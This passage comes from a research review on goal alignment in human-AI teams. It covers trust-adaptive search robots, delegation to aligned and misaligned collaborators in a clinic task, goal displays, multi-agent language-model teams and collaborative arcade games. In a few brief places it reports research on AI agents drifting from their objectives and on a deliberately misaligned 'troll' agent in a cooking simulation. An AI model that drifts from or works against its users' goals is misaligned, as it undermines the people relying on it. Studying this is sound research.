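The non-learner may have recommended exactly that. With the simulation's equal costs for injury and delay, a robot with a weight of 0.5 never recommends the vehicle. Bhat and Shi do not say what costs the robots used in the experiment. If the costs were the same, participants who agreed with the non-learner at 28 sites went in without the vehicle there and used it at the other 12. They would have faced at least 11 of the 23 threats unprotected and lost at least 55 points of health. This is a poor result for anyone who puts health first, but much better than the result of obeying the robot every time.

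The example also shows that matching weights may not be enough if the person and the robot measure losses of health and time differently. Under the scoring formula, a person with a weight of 0.5 should use the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 20%, because the share of her health lost to an injury is five times the share of her time spent deploying the vehicle. A robot with the same weight but the simulation's values for those losses would advise her to go straight in at every site.

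If the robot had controlled the vehicle, the difference in weights would have affected the score directly. Because people could overrule it, some of the harm may have appeared as effort and frustration rather than a lower score. The experiment cannot show how much people's final say protected the score, because participants never played a mission without an adviser or with a robot that acted on its own. Bhat and Shi do not report how often participants used the vehicle with each robot, so it is unclear whether their choices stayed the same.

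### What a good first guess is worth

The largest difference in score was between the two experiments. Teams with the non-learner averaged 61.5 points when its weights came from the informed prior and 45.9 when they came from the uniform one. The non-learner cannot correct bad starting weights, so this 15.6-point gap may mean that good ones matter to performance. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 25 points for the gap.

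The gap was much smaller for the adaptive learner, at 55.8 against 51.6, which is consistent with learning making up for most of a poor start. The agreement results are consistent with this too. Starting from a uniform prior, the adaptive learner matched people's choices at 35.6 sites, almost as many as the non-learner did with the informed prior. But it ended the mission with less trust, at 0.64 against 0.81. Early advice that did not suit people may have done lasting damage to their trust.

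None of this properly tests the prior. Bhat and Shi did not compare the scores statistically across experiments. The two experiments had different participants, and the paper does not describe them as randomly assigned between the two. The scores are also hard to compare because the two groups may have stated different weights. If teams typically finished with a larger share of their health left than of their time, a group that cared more about health would score higher for the same play.

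The 15-point gap is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people made much the same choices whatever the robot advised. If they had, the robot's starting weights could not have changed the score that much. Either the advice influenced people more than Bhat and colleagues suppose, or the two groups differed in some other way, such as their willingness to take risks.

A good prior is easiest to find when users are similar, because the average weight of past users then suits most new ones. The students were similar, and Bhat and Shi expect most people to put health before time in this task. The average would work badly for a group in which half the people gave health a weight of 0.2 and half gave it 0.8, because 0.5 would be far from everyone's weight. They give the example of a rehabilitation robot that sets a patient's exercises. Some patients will accept more pain to recover quickly and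 others will not, so a robot that treated them all as average would often be wrong. Bhat and Shi argue that adapting to each person becomes essential when users are more varied than their students were.

### How much time pressure there was

Participants were probably not in much of a hurry, although the search mission had a deadline and the screen showed the time remaining throughout. They had 37.5 seconds per site on average. In Bhat and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people took 51.5 minutes to search 100 houses in an earlier version of the game, or about 31 seconds each. At that pace, 40 sites would take about 21 minutes. Deploying the vehicle took about five seconds longer in the later version, which would add less than three and a half minutes if participants used it at every site.

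Taking longer to decide also had little effect on the score. Ten extra seconds on a decision used up 0.7% of the mission's time, which took only 0.2 points from someone with a weight of 0.3 on time. The clock stopped while participants rated their trust, and the rating screen reminded them of the scan, the advice, their own choice and the outcome, so they could review the robot's record 40 times per mission without losing any time. In a real emergency, a team would have to use mission time for any such review.

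The two experiments therefore tested a trade-off between health and time more than decisions under time pressure. The researchers did not vary the deadline, so they could not tell whether adaptation helps more when people are rushed. It might, because rushed people would find it harder to filter out bad advice. The lower workload with the adaptive learner could also improve scores if people had less attention to spare. The game gave people time to check the advice, so neither effect was measurable.

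A tight deadline could also change people's weights during a mission, but all three robots treated a person's preferences as constant. According to the University of Michigan's press release, someone with very little time left may take more risks to finish. A robot that had learned that person's weights in the first half of the mission would then give overly cautious advice near the end, when the person had the least time to correct it.

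### Follow-up work

In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (2025), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues drop the assumption of constant weights. They used an online study to learn how people's weights depend on the state of the mission, then ran simulations to compare a robot that used these changing weights with one that used constant weights. The robot with changing weights achieved better trust and team performance, especially in missions that passed through a wider range of states. But the researchers deliberately set the risk levels to bring out a difference between the robots, and they present the work as a starting point for an experiment with people.

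Bhat's online list of *Publications*, which runs to 2025, does not include that experiment or any later study in which people play the search mission. The earlier paper on the uniform-prior design also reports higher trust and agreement for the adaptive learner, but it is not an independent replication if, as is probable, its 12 engineering students were among the 24 in the second experiment. Bhat and colleagues mention in it that they were still collecting data. They conclude that performance improved as well as trust, but they report no team score.

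Research by another group, using a different task, supports the finding about reliance. In *Building Human-Aware AI*, Narayanan (2026) found that people were more likely to rely on an AI's recommendations when the values it exhibited matched their own, but not when it merely claimed to share their values. The adaptive learner likewise gained people's trust through its recommendations, without stating its priorities.

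Narayanan also found that an AI's predictions can change people's ethical preferences afterwards. If advice has a similar effect on how people balance health against time, one robot could have influenced the weights that participants stated before their next mission, which Bhat and Shi used to score the next robot. Rotating the order of the robots spreads this effect across the three conditions but does not remove it.

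## Choosing patients: whom people let decide for them

People in the search mission judged the robot's advice one site at a time and could ignore any part of it. In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Lee (2024) instead had people choose between keeping their own plan and accepting a collaborator's plan in full. Lee varied whether the collaborator shared the goals of the task, and recorded what people chose and how good the result was.

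### Thirteen patients out of twenty

The 132 participants, mostly from one large university, each joined a video call and imagined being a doctor at a primary care clinic. A spreadsheet listed 20 patients, and the clinic could treat 13 of them. Each patient had scores from 1 to 5 for profit (the money the clinic would earn), relationship (the goodwill the treatment would build) and severity (how serious the condition was).

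Lee gave participants two goals. One was to make the total of all three kinds of points as high as possible. The other was to keep relationship points at least 10 above profit points, which Lee presented as a new guideline from the doctors' union. Each point short of this target would cost the clinic 10% of its clients, and the scoring took off the same share:

score = total points × (1 − 0.1 × points short of the target).

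A list with 150 points and a margin of 9 is one point short, so it scores 135. If profit points equal or exceed relationship points, the clinic loses all its clients and the score is zero.

After a participant had chosen a list, Lee introduced a fictitious collaborator who had supposedly chosen from the same 20 patients. Lee had prepared the collaborators' recommendations in advance. The participant read a three-sentence description of whether the collaborator was a person or an automated system, where it had worked before, and how it usually prioritised profit and relationship. The participant then saw the collaborator's totals for profit, relationship, severity and all points together, but not which patients were on its list.

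The aligned collaborators offered the best possible list, the one with the highest total among those that met the target. The misaligned collaborators offered a list with the same total, but it missed the target because they favoured the wrong kind of points.

### Who accepted, and what it did to the score

Of the 66 people with an aligned collaborator, 39 accepted the offer. None of the 66 with a misaligned collaborator did.

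| Collaborator | Accepted the collaborator's list | Had already found the best total | Ended with the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned human | 24 | 6 | 26 |
| Aligned automation | 15 | 4 | 18 |
| Misaligned human | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Misaligned automation | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Lee found no significant difference in delegation between human and automated collaborators (p = 0.150), but the test left out people who refused to delegate. It compared only the 24 people who accepted the aligned human's list with the 15 who accepted the aligned automation's. The four groups probably had 33 people each, which would make the acceptance rates 73% and 45%. On those figures, a standard test that includes the refusals gives p = 0.02, or 0.045 with a correction for small samples, so the preference for the human may be real.

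Some of the reasons people gave for choosing the human had little to do with goals. They thought the human knew more about the field, or wanted to spare the collaborator's feelings, and some considered the collaborator's chances of promotion. Many saw the task as a moral one, whereas Lee had expected them to see it as numerical and prefer automation. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) found in *Capable but Amoral?* that people consider human experts more morally trustworthy than AI ones, though less capable, which would fit a preference for the human in a moral task.

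The aligned collaborators also raised the team's score. Before the offer, 10 of the 66 people in the aligned groups had found the best total, and afterwards 44 had it. The increase came from 34 people who swapped a weaker list for the collaborator's. The other five who accepted already had the best total.

This is a gain in objective performance, which the search mission did not detect, but it follows from the design, because accepting the best possible list can only raise a person's score or leave it unchanged. A real collaborator with the same goals could still choose patients badly, and accepting its list might then lower the score. Lee's experiment shows how many people accept an aligned collaborator's list when that list is perfect.

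### A different priority or a bad offer

The misaligned collaborators had different priorities, but they also made a much worse offer. The best total was 153 points, but a list with that total scores only about 138 if it is one point short of the target, and less if it is further short. Nearly all participants had met the target themselves, and even those who had put another goal ahead of the highest total averaged 146. A typical participant would therefore have lost at least 8 points by accepting, and could have refused for that reason alone, whatever she thought of the collaborator's priorities.

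The confound is even clearer in terms of goal weights. Lee's total counts every point equally, so each kind has a weight of one third. The aligned and misaligned lists had the same total, so they were equally good by those weights, and only the rule and its penalty made one better than the other.

People's expectations of an AI's accuracy can affect how much they delegate to it, even when goals don't differ. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people handed over more decisions when they were more confident that an AI would be correct, across tasks on grammar, travel and questions about images. A collaborator that misses a clearly stated target may therefore seem incompetent as well as misaligned.

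A study would need at least two more collaborators to separate the two explanations. One would put severity first but still meet the target. The other would share the participant's goals but miss the target by mistake. If people accepted the first and refused the second, the penalty would explain Lee's result better than the priorities do.

It can make sense to accept a collaborator with different priorities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of people who let a financial adviser invest for them despite fees they would rather not pay. It finds that someone willing to delegate every kind of decision needs an agent whose values match theirs almost perfectly. For a particular set of decisions, however, a capable agent with different values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned but less capable one. Lee's misaligned collaborators had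 no such advantage, since their total was no higher than the aligned collaborator's.

Lee studies delegation because overloaded health workers need to hand over decisions. Delegating saved the participants no work, though, since they had finished their own lists before the collaborator appeared. They could also take as long as they liked to choose patients and consider the offer, unlike clinicians who sort casualties under time pressure.

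Lee's participants could also check the offer easily, because the totals were enough to work out the score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delegating to an AI before seeing its answer from adopting an answer after seeing it, and Lee's participants were closer to the second situation. In the quiz matches studied in that paper, expert players handled the suggestions they saw well. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and wrong ones misled them 1.7% of the time. People who have to delegate before seeing an answer can't check it first, so they have more reason to care about the machine's priorities.

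### Goals that people brought with them

When Lee asked participants to explain their decisions, 42 of the 132 (32%) turned out to have adopted goals of their own. Of these, 38 put severity first, and several said it should always come first in healthcare. Their lists averaged 146 points out of a possible 153, a loss of about 5%. Scoring lower did not reduce their reward, because everyone received either a course credit or a place in a prize draw.

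Whether they did worse depends on whose weights are used to score the list, and Lee scores it by an outside rule. Suppose a participant counts each severity point double (a weight of 0.5 on severity and 0.25 on each of the others). If her list has 7 fewer total points than the collaborator's, she should still prefer her own list when it has more than 7 extra severity points, or a little over half a point for each of the 13 patients.

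All 38 kept their own lists. Lee does not report how many of them had an aligned collaborator, but with random assignment about 19 would have. They would then account for about 19 of the 27 refusals in the aligned groups. Of the other 47 people in those groups, 39 would have accepted, or 83%, compared with 59% for the aligned groups as a whole. On this estimate, many refusals came from people whose collaborator was aligned with the instructions but not with their own priorities.

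The estimate is rough, partly because Lee asked about goals only after the decision. Someone who put severity first at the start may have described her goals differently in the interview, after accepting the collaborator's list.

Any experiment that assigns goal weights can have this problem. In the scout game, a commander who cared more about bombs than her instructions required would have misled the scouts about the weights they were supposed to learn. In the search mission, people stated their own weights, which avoided the problem.

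Lee suggests a follow-up in which the collaborator adapts to each participant's goals, perhaps by recommending a list with the same totals as the participant's own. The alignment would then be real, but accepting a list with the same totals cannot change the participant's score. The experiment could therefore measure delegation but not any effect on performance.

### Shared goals without a broken rule

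Verberne, Ham and Midden removed a similar confound in a cruise control experiment. In *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, they had 61 people rank three driving goals: comfort, energy efficiency and speed. Participants then read descriptions of systems that had either the same ranking or the reverse. The researchers left out safety, which had been one of the goals in an earlier experiment, since people there might have distrusted a system with different priorities simply because it seemed unsafe.

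People still trusted the systems that had their own ranking more, rating them 4.40 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.95 for the others. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is used to detect an effect only in the predicted direction; a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence on acceptability was stronger. On a scale from −2 to 2, people rated systems with shared goals 0.58 and systems with reversed goals −0.10 (p < 0.01).

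Trust depended more on how much the system did than on whose goals it had. A system that only told the driver when to accelerate or brake scored 4.78 for trust, while one that took over without giving any information scored 3.65. Participants never used the systems, so the experiment measured what they thought of shared goals but did not test delegation or driving performance. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) also found higher trust in agents that people rated as having similar values, though this is only a correlation.

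People sometimes take advice from a machine with different priorities. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide who should receive a kidney, either without AI advice or with recommendations from an AI whose ethical values were similar or dissimilar to their own. When people disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch to its choice if its values were similar to theirs. But the AI with dissimilar values had a larger effect on decisions overall.

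Both findings can be true because a dissimilar AI disagrees with people more often. Suppose the similar AI disagrees in 10% of cases and people switch to its choice in 40% of those, while the dissimilar AI disagrees in 50% of cases and people switch in 20% of those. The similar AI then changes 4% of all decisions and the dissimilar one changes 10%. A misaligned adviser can therefore have a lot of influence even if people seldom accept its advice.

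A person and an adviser can also agree on a decision but not on the values behind it, or on the values but not the decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and built three AI advisers for each person. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and justified it with those values. The second recommended the same option but justified it with a competing value. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option.

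After reading the advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas, people most often wanted to ask the third adviser (40% of choices, against 31% for the fully aligned adviser and 29% for the other). They may have wanted to hear an alternative argued in terms they cared about.

This preference disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. They declined all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act for them in the same tasks. Those who did let an adviser act chose the three almost equally often. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and people chose without seeing what the advisers would do. Every adviser also matched the person in at least one of the two respects, so the experiment did not test whether people would refuse an adviser that matched them in neither.

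### When people have to guess a machine's priorities

Lee told participants what the collaborator usually prioritised. Without such a description, people tend to assume that a machine's choices will resemble their own. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, for example about risk and sharing money, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose for a human user. On average, the predictions were much closer to human choices than to the model's. Participants also tended to predict that the model would choose as they themselves had, which the paper calls self-projection. People with more experience of such systems predicted no better.

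He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this leads to bad delegation. Suppose a person wants to donate to a charity. The right amount depends on how effective the charity is and on θ, the difference between her generosity and the average person's. An AI knows how effective the charity is but always gives what the average person would want to give. Her loss is the square of the gap between the amount given and her ideal, so she loses θ² if she delegates. If she wrongly believes that the AI will go halfway towards her own taste, she expects to lose only (θ/2)². Researching the charity herself would let her give exactly the right amount, but she would lose 2 in time and attention. If she guessed without research, she would lose 9.

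With θ = 2, she expects to lose 1 by delegating, so she delegates, but she loses 4. Someone with the more unusual taste of θ = 4 expects to lose 4 by delegating, so she does the research herself and loses only 2. The person whose priorities are closer to the machine's does worse because she mistakenly delegates.

Being in a hurry would raise the cost of research. If it rose from 2 to 5, the person with θ = 2 would be right to delegate, because even her true loss of 4 is less than 5. But the person with θ = 4 would now delegate too, expecting to lose 4 and actually losing 16.

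## Telling teammates about goals: a tool-fetching experiment and language-model agents

In He and colleagues' model, people delegate badly because they wrongly predict what the AI will do. The obvious remedy is to make goals explicit. A person can tell the machine her goals, or the machine can show her the goals it has inferred. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested the second option in a game where the person's and the machine's goals did not conflict.

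### Fetching the right tool

The participant plays a worker who walks across a grid to one of four numbered stations. An AI agent, the fetcher, has to bring her the tool for that station, but must infer from her movements which station is hers. The score is the number of steps until the fetcher reaches her with the tool, and fewer is better. The worker and the fetcher share a goal, so the fetcher's mistakes come from missing information, not different priorities.

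The fetcher keeps a probability for each station. When the worker steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all four to sum to 1. It commits to a station once that station's probability passes 0.95. If several stations tie for most likely, it moves in a direction that suits all of them, or waits if there isn't one.

Suppose the fetcher starts by giving each of the four stations a 25% probability. If the worker's first step leads away from the three wrong stations, the probability of the right one rises to 87%, and a second such step takes it past 99%. If her first step leads away from only two stations, the other two have 48% each and the fetcher can't commit yet. She can therefore help by taking a short route that also makes her destination clear, much as the person in the paperclip example helped the robot by making one item of each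 kind.

Amitai and colleagues compared three groups. One saw nothing of the fetcher's beliefs, a second always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, and a third could press a button to see them. The researchers recruited 313 people online and analysed data from 279, after excluding those who gave incomplete responses, failed attention checks or were outliers. Each person played four scenarios of rising difficulty three times, then answered questionnaires about workload and satisfaction.

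| Measure | F (2 and about 276 degrees of freedom) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 0.036 | 0.965 |
| Time taken | 0.075 | 0.928 |
| Satisfaction | 2.24 | 0.11 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 1.455 | 0.235 |

F compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, and chance alone gives a value of about 1. None of the four measures differed significantly between groups, and the average number of steps was almost identical. If each group had about 93 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between any two groups would extend to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The search mission, with 24 people, was too small to show that a large benefit was unlikely.

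### What participants wrote about the fetcher

Amitai and colleagues still conclude, from written answers to open questions, that the information improved how people perceived the collaboration. They used ChatGPT to find themes in the answers and differences between the groups, and the first author checked the results.

In the group that never saw the possible stations, 36% were confused by the fetcher, and some thought it moved at random. In the group that always saw them, 49% said they deliberately tried to influence the fetcher, and half noticed that it waited until it was more confident. In the group with the button, 40% said they understood the fetcher's logic in ambiguous situations, but 45% found it inefficient or unresponsive.

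These answers suggest that the display helped people understand the fetcher, but they are weak evidence of a stronger sense of collaboration. ChatGPT had instructions to look for differences, and the percentages are hard to compare because they describe different themes in different groups. Amitai and colleagues also write that people with the information felt more satisfied, but the satisfaction scores do not confirm this.

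### How information about goals can mislead or slow people

One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that people didn't need the display. Across all groups, 65% noticed that the fetcher responded to the worker's direction. Among those who saw no display, 40% said they tried to signal their station early, which is what a good player should do anyway. People who pressed the button more often did not score better or report more satisfaction.

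Amitai and colleagues suggest that the display may also have had drawbacks that cancelled out its benefits. Reading it could briefly overload people at a critical point without raising their average workload score. People could also misinterpret it. For example, a worker who sees that two stations are still possible might take a detour to rule one out. If both tools lie in the same direction, the detour gains nothing because the fetcher was already going the right way. Amitai and colleagues did not measure either effect.

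*OnGoal* (2025) describes a tool that tracks a person's goals during a conversation with a language model and evaluates whether the model's answers meet them. Participants found the tool's explanations useful for spotting where the model had misinterpreted a goal, but some felt confused or misled when its evaluations didn't fit their view of their writing.

The tool-fetching score counted steps and not seconds, so participants could study the display without losing points.

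The experiment also did not test the most direct way to make the goal explicit, which is to tell the fetcher the right station at the start. The fetcher would then not need to infer the goal, which should save steps whenever the worker's early movements are ambiguous. People can easily do this with language-model agents by writing down their goals.

### Written goals for agents that work for weeks

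Some of these agents now work alongside people for days or weeks, using shared files that contain goals, plans and earlier results. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) conclude that each person or agent in such work needs to know who knows what, who can do what, and when to rely on whom. Goals, plans and responsibilities must be clear enough for one participant to build on another's work. Participants also need to know the reasons and assumptions behind the information they use. They can hold different views, as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate.

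Writing a goal down doesn't guarantee this. Lindley and colleagues studied a machine-learning research team that set quarterly objectives and planned its work in two-week blocks. Its members described times when everyone thought they had the same objective but differed subtly about priorities, what counted as success, or what to do next. Since nobody openly disagreed, the team often didn't notice the differences until its next meeting. Agents increased these differences by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

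In a second team, made up of scientists working with biological data, an agent asked structured questions before it began an analysis. Three people gave three different answers to one question. The team discussed such questions aloud and reached agreement, but much of the discussion never made it into the files the agent used. A colleague or agent who later read those files would know what the team had decided but often not why.

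A reader who doesn't know the reasons has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Suppose someone writes a file instructing an agent to finish an analysis by Friday and keep errors low. The writer might accept a delay until Monday in return for another round of checks, while the agent treats Friday as fixed. Both interpretations fit the file because it lists the two goals without ranking or weighting them. A human colleague might ask which matters more, but Lindley and colleagues cite research by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did less than people to check that they and their conversation partner understood each other.

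Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose a more detailed record of goals that both people and AI systems can read. Each goal would have entries for what the person wants to achieve, who is responsible, who else is involved, when and where the work happens, why the goal matters and how to reach it. The "why" entry would link the goal to broader goals, and the "how" entry would link it to smaller steps. The record would also show whether a goal is still active, how it has changed, and whether a person wrote it or a system suggested it.

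Molinaro and colleagues want both people and AI systems to contribute to this record. They cite research by Bond and colleagues showing that people often forget to list goals that they later recognise as important. An AI system could suggest some of these from a person's documents and messages, but those mostly concern past work and may not show what the person wants next. In another cited study, by Chi and colleagues, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want people to approve the goals that guide an AI's work.

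This proposal includes no experiment, so it has no findings on whether such a record improves joint performance. Tankelevitch and Rintel (2026), in *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, make a similar case based on earlier research and a review of commercial tools. They found that the tools help people track goals but not articulate them, align them or use them in context.

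A deadline gives some idea of urgency, and Molinaro and colleagues suggest that a more advanced version could flag conflicting goals, but none of the entries covers how important one goal is relative to another.

An agent may also fail to act on an accurate record. Molinaro and colleagues point to research on agents that drift from their original objective during long tasks, and they describe their proposal as infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to it. Lindley and colleagues cite the closest performance result, from a study in which Gloaguen and colleagues gave coding agents files describing the context of their work. The files made the agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success.

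### How a written goal goes out of date

A written goal can be out of date within a week. Lindley and colleagues saw this in their own work between March and October 2026. They kept goals, specifications and transcripts of 186 meetings in a shared store, and their agents consulted the goals and specifications first. But those files often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed in meetings and drafts.

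In one case, the team planned to demonstrate its technology to an engineering group and explore a possible collaboration. One file stated the purpose of the meeting, another set out the plan, and an agent used both to prepare a presentation. The files could stay the same even if revisions to the presentation departed from the plan, and even after the meeting was over and its purpose was no longer current. An agent that read them later would need to know whether the goal still applied, whether a later decision had replaced it, and how far the team still accepted it.

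Lindley and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which team members build a shared understanding, act on it, gradually diverge and then rebuild it. They suggest rebuilding it before an action that would be hard to undo or would affect other people's work. Their three cases were small, one involved the researchers themselves, and nobody has yet tested the framework on new teams.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a goal has changed since someone recorded it. If acting on the old version would waste five hours, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so a ten-minute question is worth asking. If the agent could redo the work in half an hour, the expected loss is only three minutes, and the question would take more time than it saves. Molinaro and colleagues also warn that asking people to confirm every change would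 burden them.

A machine can also look for changes of goal itself. The fetcher could do this because its probabilities never reach zero, but it would be slow. Suppose the worker takes two steps towards the first station and away from the other three, then changes her mind. She would need to take two steps away from only the first station to make all four equally likely again. After five such steps towards the first station, she would need five. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, propose a method that looks specifically for a change of goal. Their robot tracks several sequences of actions the person might be following and checks whether each is still plausible.

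According to a summary by CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency, *Human-robot teams depend on alignment*, a *Nature Electronics* article led by Dana Kulić, similarly argues that teams have to maintain alignment because tasks and conditions change and a robot's abilities may vary with the context. Alignment here means a shared, current understanding of each teammate's abilities, the situation, and everyone's roles and timing, not a match between goal weights.

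They also argue that more communication is not always better, because it can distract people and add to their workload. The right information has to reach the right teammate at the right time and in a useful form. The article presents an argument for design and research, and they say the field still needs ways to measure when misalignment matters and how much it affects performance.

### Changing a language model's priorities

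The most direct test would give a language model different priorities, pair it with a person and score what they produce together. A limited search found no such experiments from 2025 or 2026. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise describes direct non-cooperative dynamics between people and AI as largely unexplored.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a fact-checking study with 182 people that comes close to this design. *Understanding successful human–AI teaming* (Attig, Winzer and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same study in full. Participants corrected factual errors in encyclopedic articles with four versions of a chatbot, using each version for three articles. The first version helped with the corrections. The second also provided sources without being asked. The third simplified the text instead, which conflicted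 with the participant's goal. The fourth did not help with factual errors but implied that it could correct spelling.

The second and third versions are useful to compare because both did something extra unprompted, but only one of them did something that fitted the person's goal. After using each version, participants rated how cooperative it seemed and how much they felt part of a team. A test of objective performance would also need to count the errors left in the finished articles and any new ones the simplification introduced.

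Experiments with teams of only language-model agents do measure joint output. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each agent served a different user. In one task, four users each wanted a software change merged before a release deadline, but the shared testing machines could not process all four in time. The score was the total value of the merged changes, as a percentage of the best possible result. In another, agents tried to get urgent patients into a fully booked clinic. They succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up a slot got a new one.

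| Task and model | Separate agents | Separate agents with added instructions | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release, Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| Software release, Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 95.3% | 84.3% |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Without the added instructions, the separate agents in the software task often merged less valuable changes first. Their order matched the order of value for only 19–49% of pairs, while a random order would match about half. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents the release manager's priorities, added a team leader and had the leader drop the lowest-priority change. The result comes from only five runs in each of three scenarios and reflects these measures combined. However, Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order and no leader. Sonnet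 5 agents also did not need a leader, but they did need an instruction to drop the last change.

The explicit priorities probably helped here because the release manager's order gave the agents a common rule for choosing between users. Each agent had started with its own user's request and no such rule. In the tool-fetching game, by contrast, the worker already knew the goal, and the display showed her only what the fetcher believed.

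In the clinic, agents often failed patients even when one of them had the relevant information. When Opus 5 agents failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts about the urgency by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. The instructions that worked best told agents to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Only the first of these is clearly about priorities, but every successful set of instructions included it.

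The clinic also provides some evidence that more communication is not always better. Opus 5 teams, whose agents shared patient notes and a calendar, succeeded 81.0% of the time when the agents could not message each other and 69.5% when they could. The effect was reversed when agents had to divide a computing budget without such notes. Opus 5 teams then achieved 30% of the best possible result with messages and 7% without them.

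No people worked in these teams, so the results don't show how a person would respond to an agent with different priorities. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt to test this. Four language-model agents, one of which may be misaligned, cook together in a simulated kitchen for 180 seconds at a time, and the score is the number of soups served. A person could replace one of the aligned agents. The misaligned agent, which the paper calls a "troll", would have to be changed to one that also aims to serve soup but gives that goal a different weight, for example by accepting fewer servings in return for less wasted food.

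## Fast-paced games: shared, separate and opposed goals

In the scout game, the search mission and the clinic, people saw what the machine proposed before they decided. In fast games, the person and the machine act at the same moment, so by the time a player notices what the other is doing, it is usually too late to object. Events also come faster than a player can think about each one.

### Two paddles on one screen

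*Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* (Bennett, Hedley and colleagues, 2023) describes an online arcade game called Team Spirit, built at the University of Newcastle in Australia. Two players each slide a paddle from side to side to deflect balls before they drop off the bottom of the screen. The players cannot talk, and their paddles can pass over each other. Each player also has to press a key whenever a signal appears at the edge of the screen. A trial lasts 45 seconds, with one, three, six or nine balls per player.

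The analysis covers 63 pairs of people and 288 people who each played with a machine. Everyone played under three sets of instructions. In the separate condition, half the balls were red and half blue, and each player could hit only one colour. In the collaborative and competitive conditions, all the balls were purple and either player could hit any of them. Players worked towards a single team score when collaborating and tried to outscore each other when competing.

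The experiment therefore varied whether the players shared a goal. It did not vary how they weighted different goals, because the main game had only one goal, hitting balls.

Players missed the most balls when they played separately, fewer when they competed and fewest when they collaborated. The separate condition is weak evidence about goals, however, because two paddles could save each purple ball but only one could save each red or blue ball. Comparing collaboration with competition is fairer because only the instructions and scoring changed. The table combines the results with paddle-movement measurements from Hedley, Bennett and colleagues (2023), *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams*.

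| Effect of collaborating instead of competing | Human pairs | Human-machine teams |
|---|---|---|
| Balls missed | 5.3 percentage points fewer | 0.6 points fewer (p = 0.071) |
| Balls a team could handle while missing 40% | 1.22 more | 0.14 more (not significant) |
| Distance between paddles, as a share of screen width | 12 points more | 3 points more |
| Time the paddles moved in step | Less | No significant difference |

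Human pairs who collaborated divided the screen between them. When they competed, they stayed closer together and moved in step more often. Teams whose paddles moved in step more of the time missed more balls (correlations of 0.66 for human pairs and 0.57 for human-machine teams).

The players' goals were only partly opposed when they competed, because each still wanted to hit as many balls as possible and a ball that nobody hit helped neither side. The harm came from two players chasing the same ball. A game in which one player gained by letting balls drop would be a stronger test of opposed goals.

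### Why sharing a goal with a machine helped so little

Bennett and colleagues used three machine partners and tuned them to miss about as often as people did, roughly 5% of balls at the lowest workload and 65% at the highest. One had learned to play by trial and error, with hits as its reward. Another calculated where and when each ball would arrive. The third made the same calculation but kept away from the person's paddle in the collaborative condition. Teams did about equally well whichever partner they had.

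Only the third machine changed its behaviour when the instructions changed. For the 192 people paired with one of the other two, only the person was given the shared goal, and the machine chased balls exactly as it did in competition. In human pairs, both players had the instructions and could adjust. It is hard to divide a screen with a partner that goes wherever the next ball is falling, which may be why collaborating helped so little. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about machines that share a person's goal.

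Bennett and colleagues suggest that people may also have made less effort to cooperate with a machine. But telling participants that their partner was a machine, rather than only that they would play with another player, had no detectable effect on performance. This counts against the suggestion, although some of those who weren't told may have guessed that their partner was a machine from how it moved.

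Neither paper shows whether shared goals mattered more as the game sped up. Players missed more balls each time the workload increased, and the effect of the instructions on miss rates also changed with workload, but Bennett and colleagues do not say whether it grew or shrank. Either is plausible. With one ball each, people missed so few that cooperation could not have reduced misses by much. With nine balls each, dividing the screen could save a lot of movement, but the players might be too busy to notice what their partner was doing. Bennett and colleagues also recorded response times to the signals at the edge of the screen, but did not fully analyse them in the paper.

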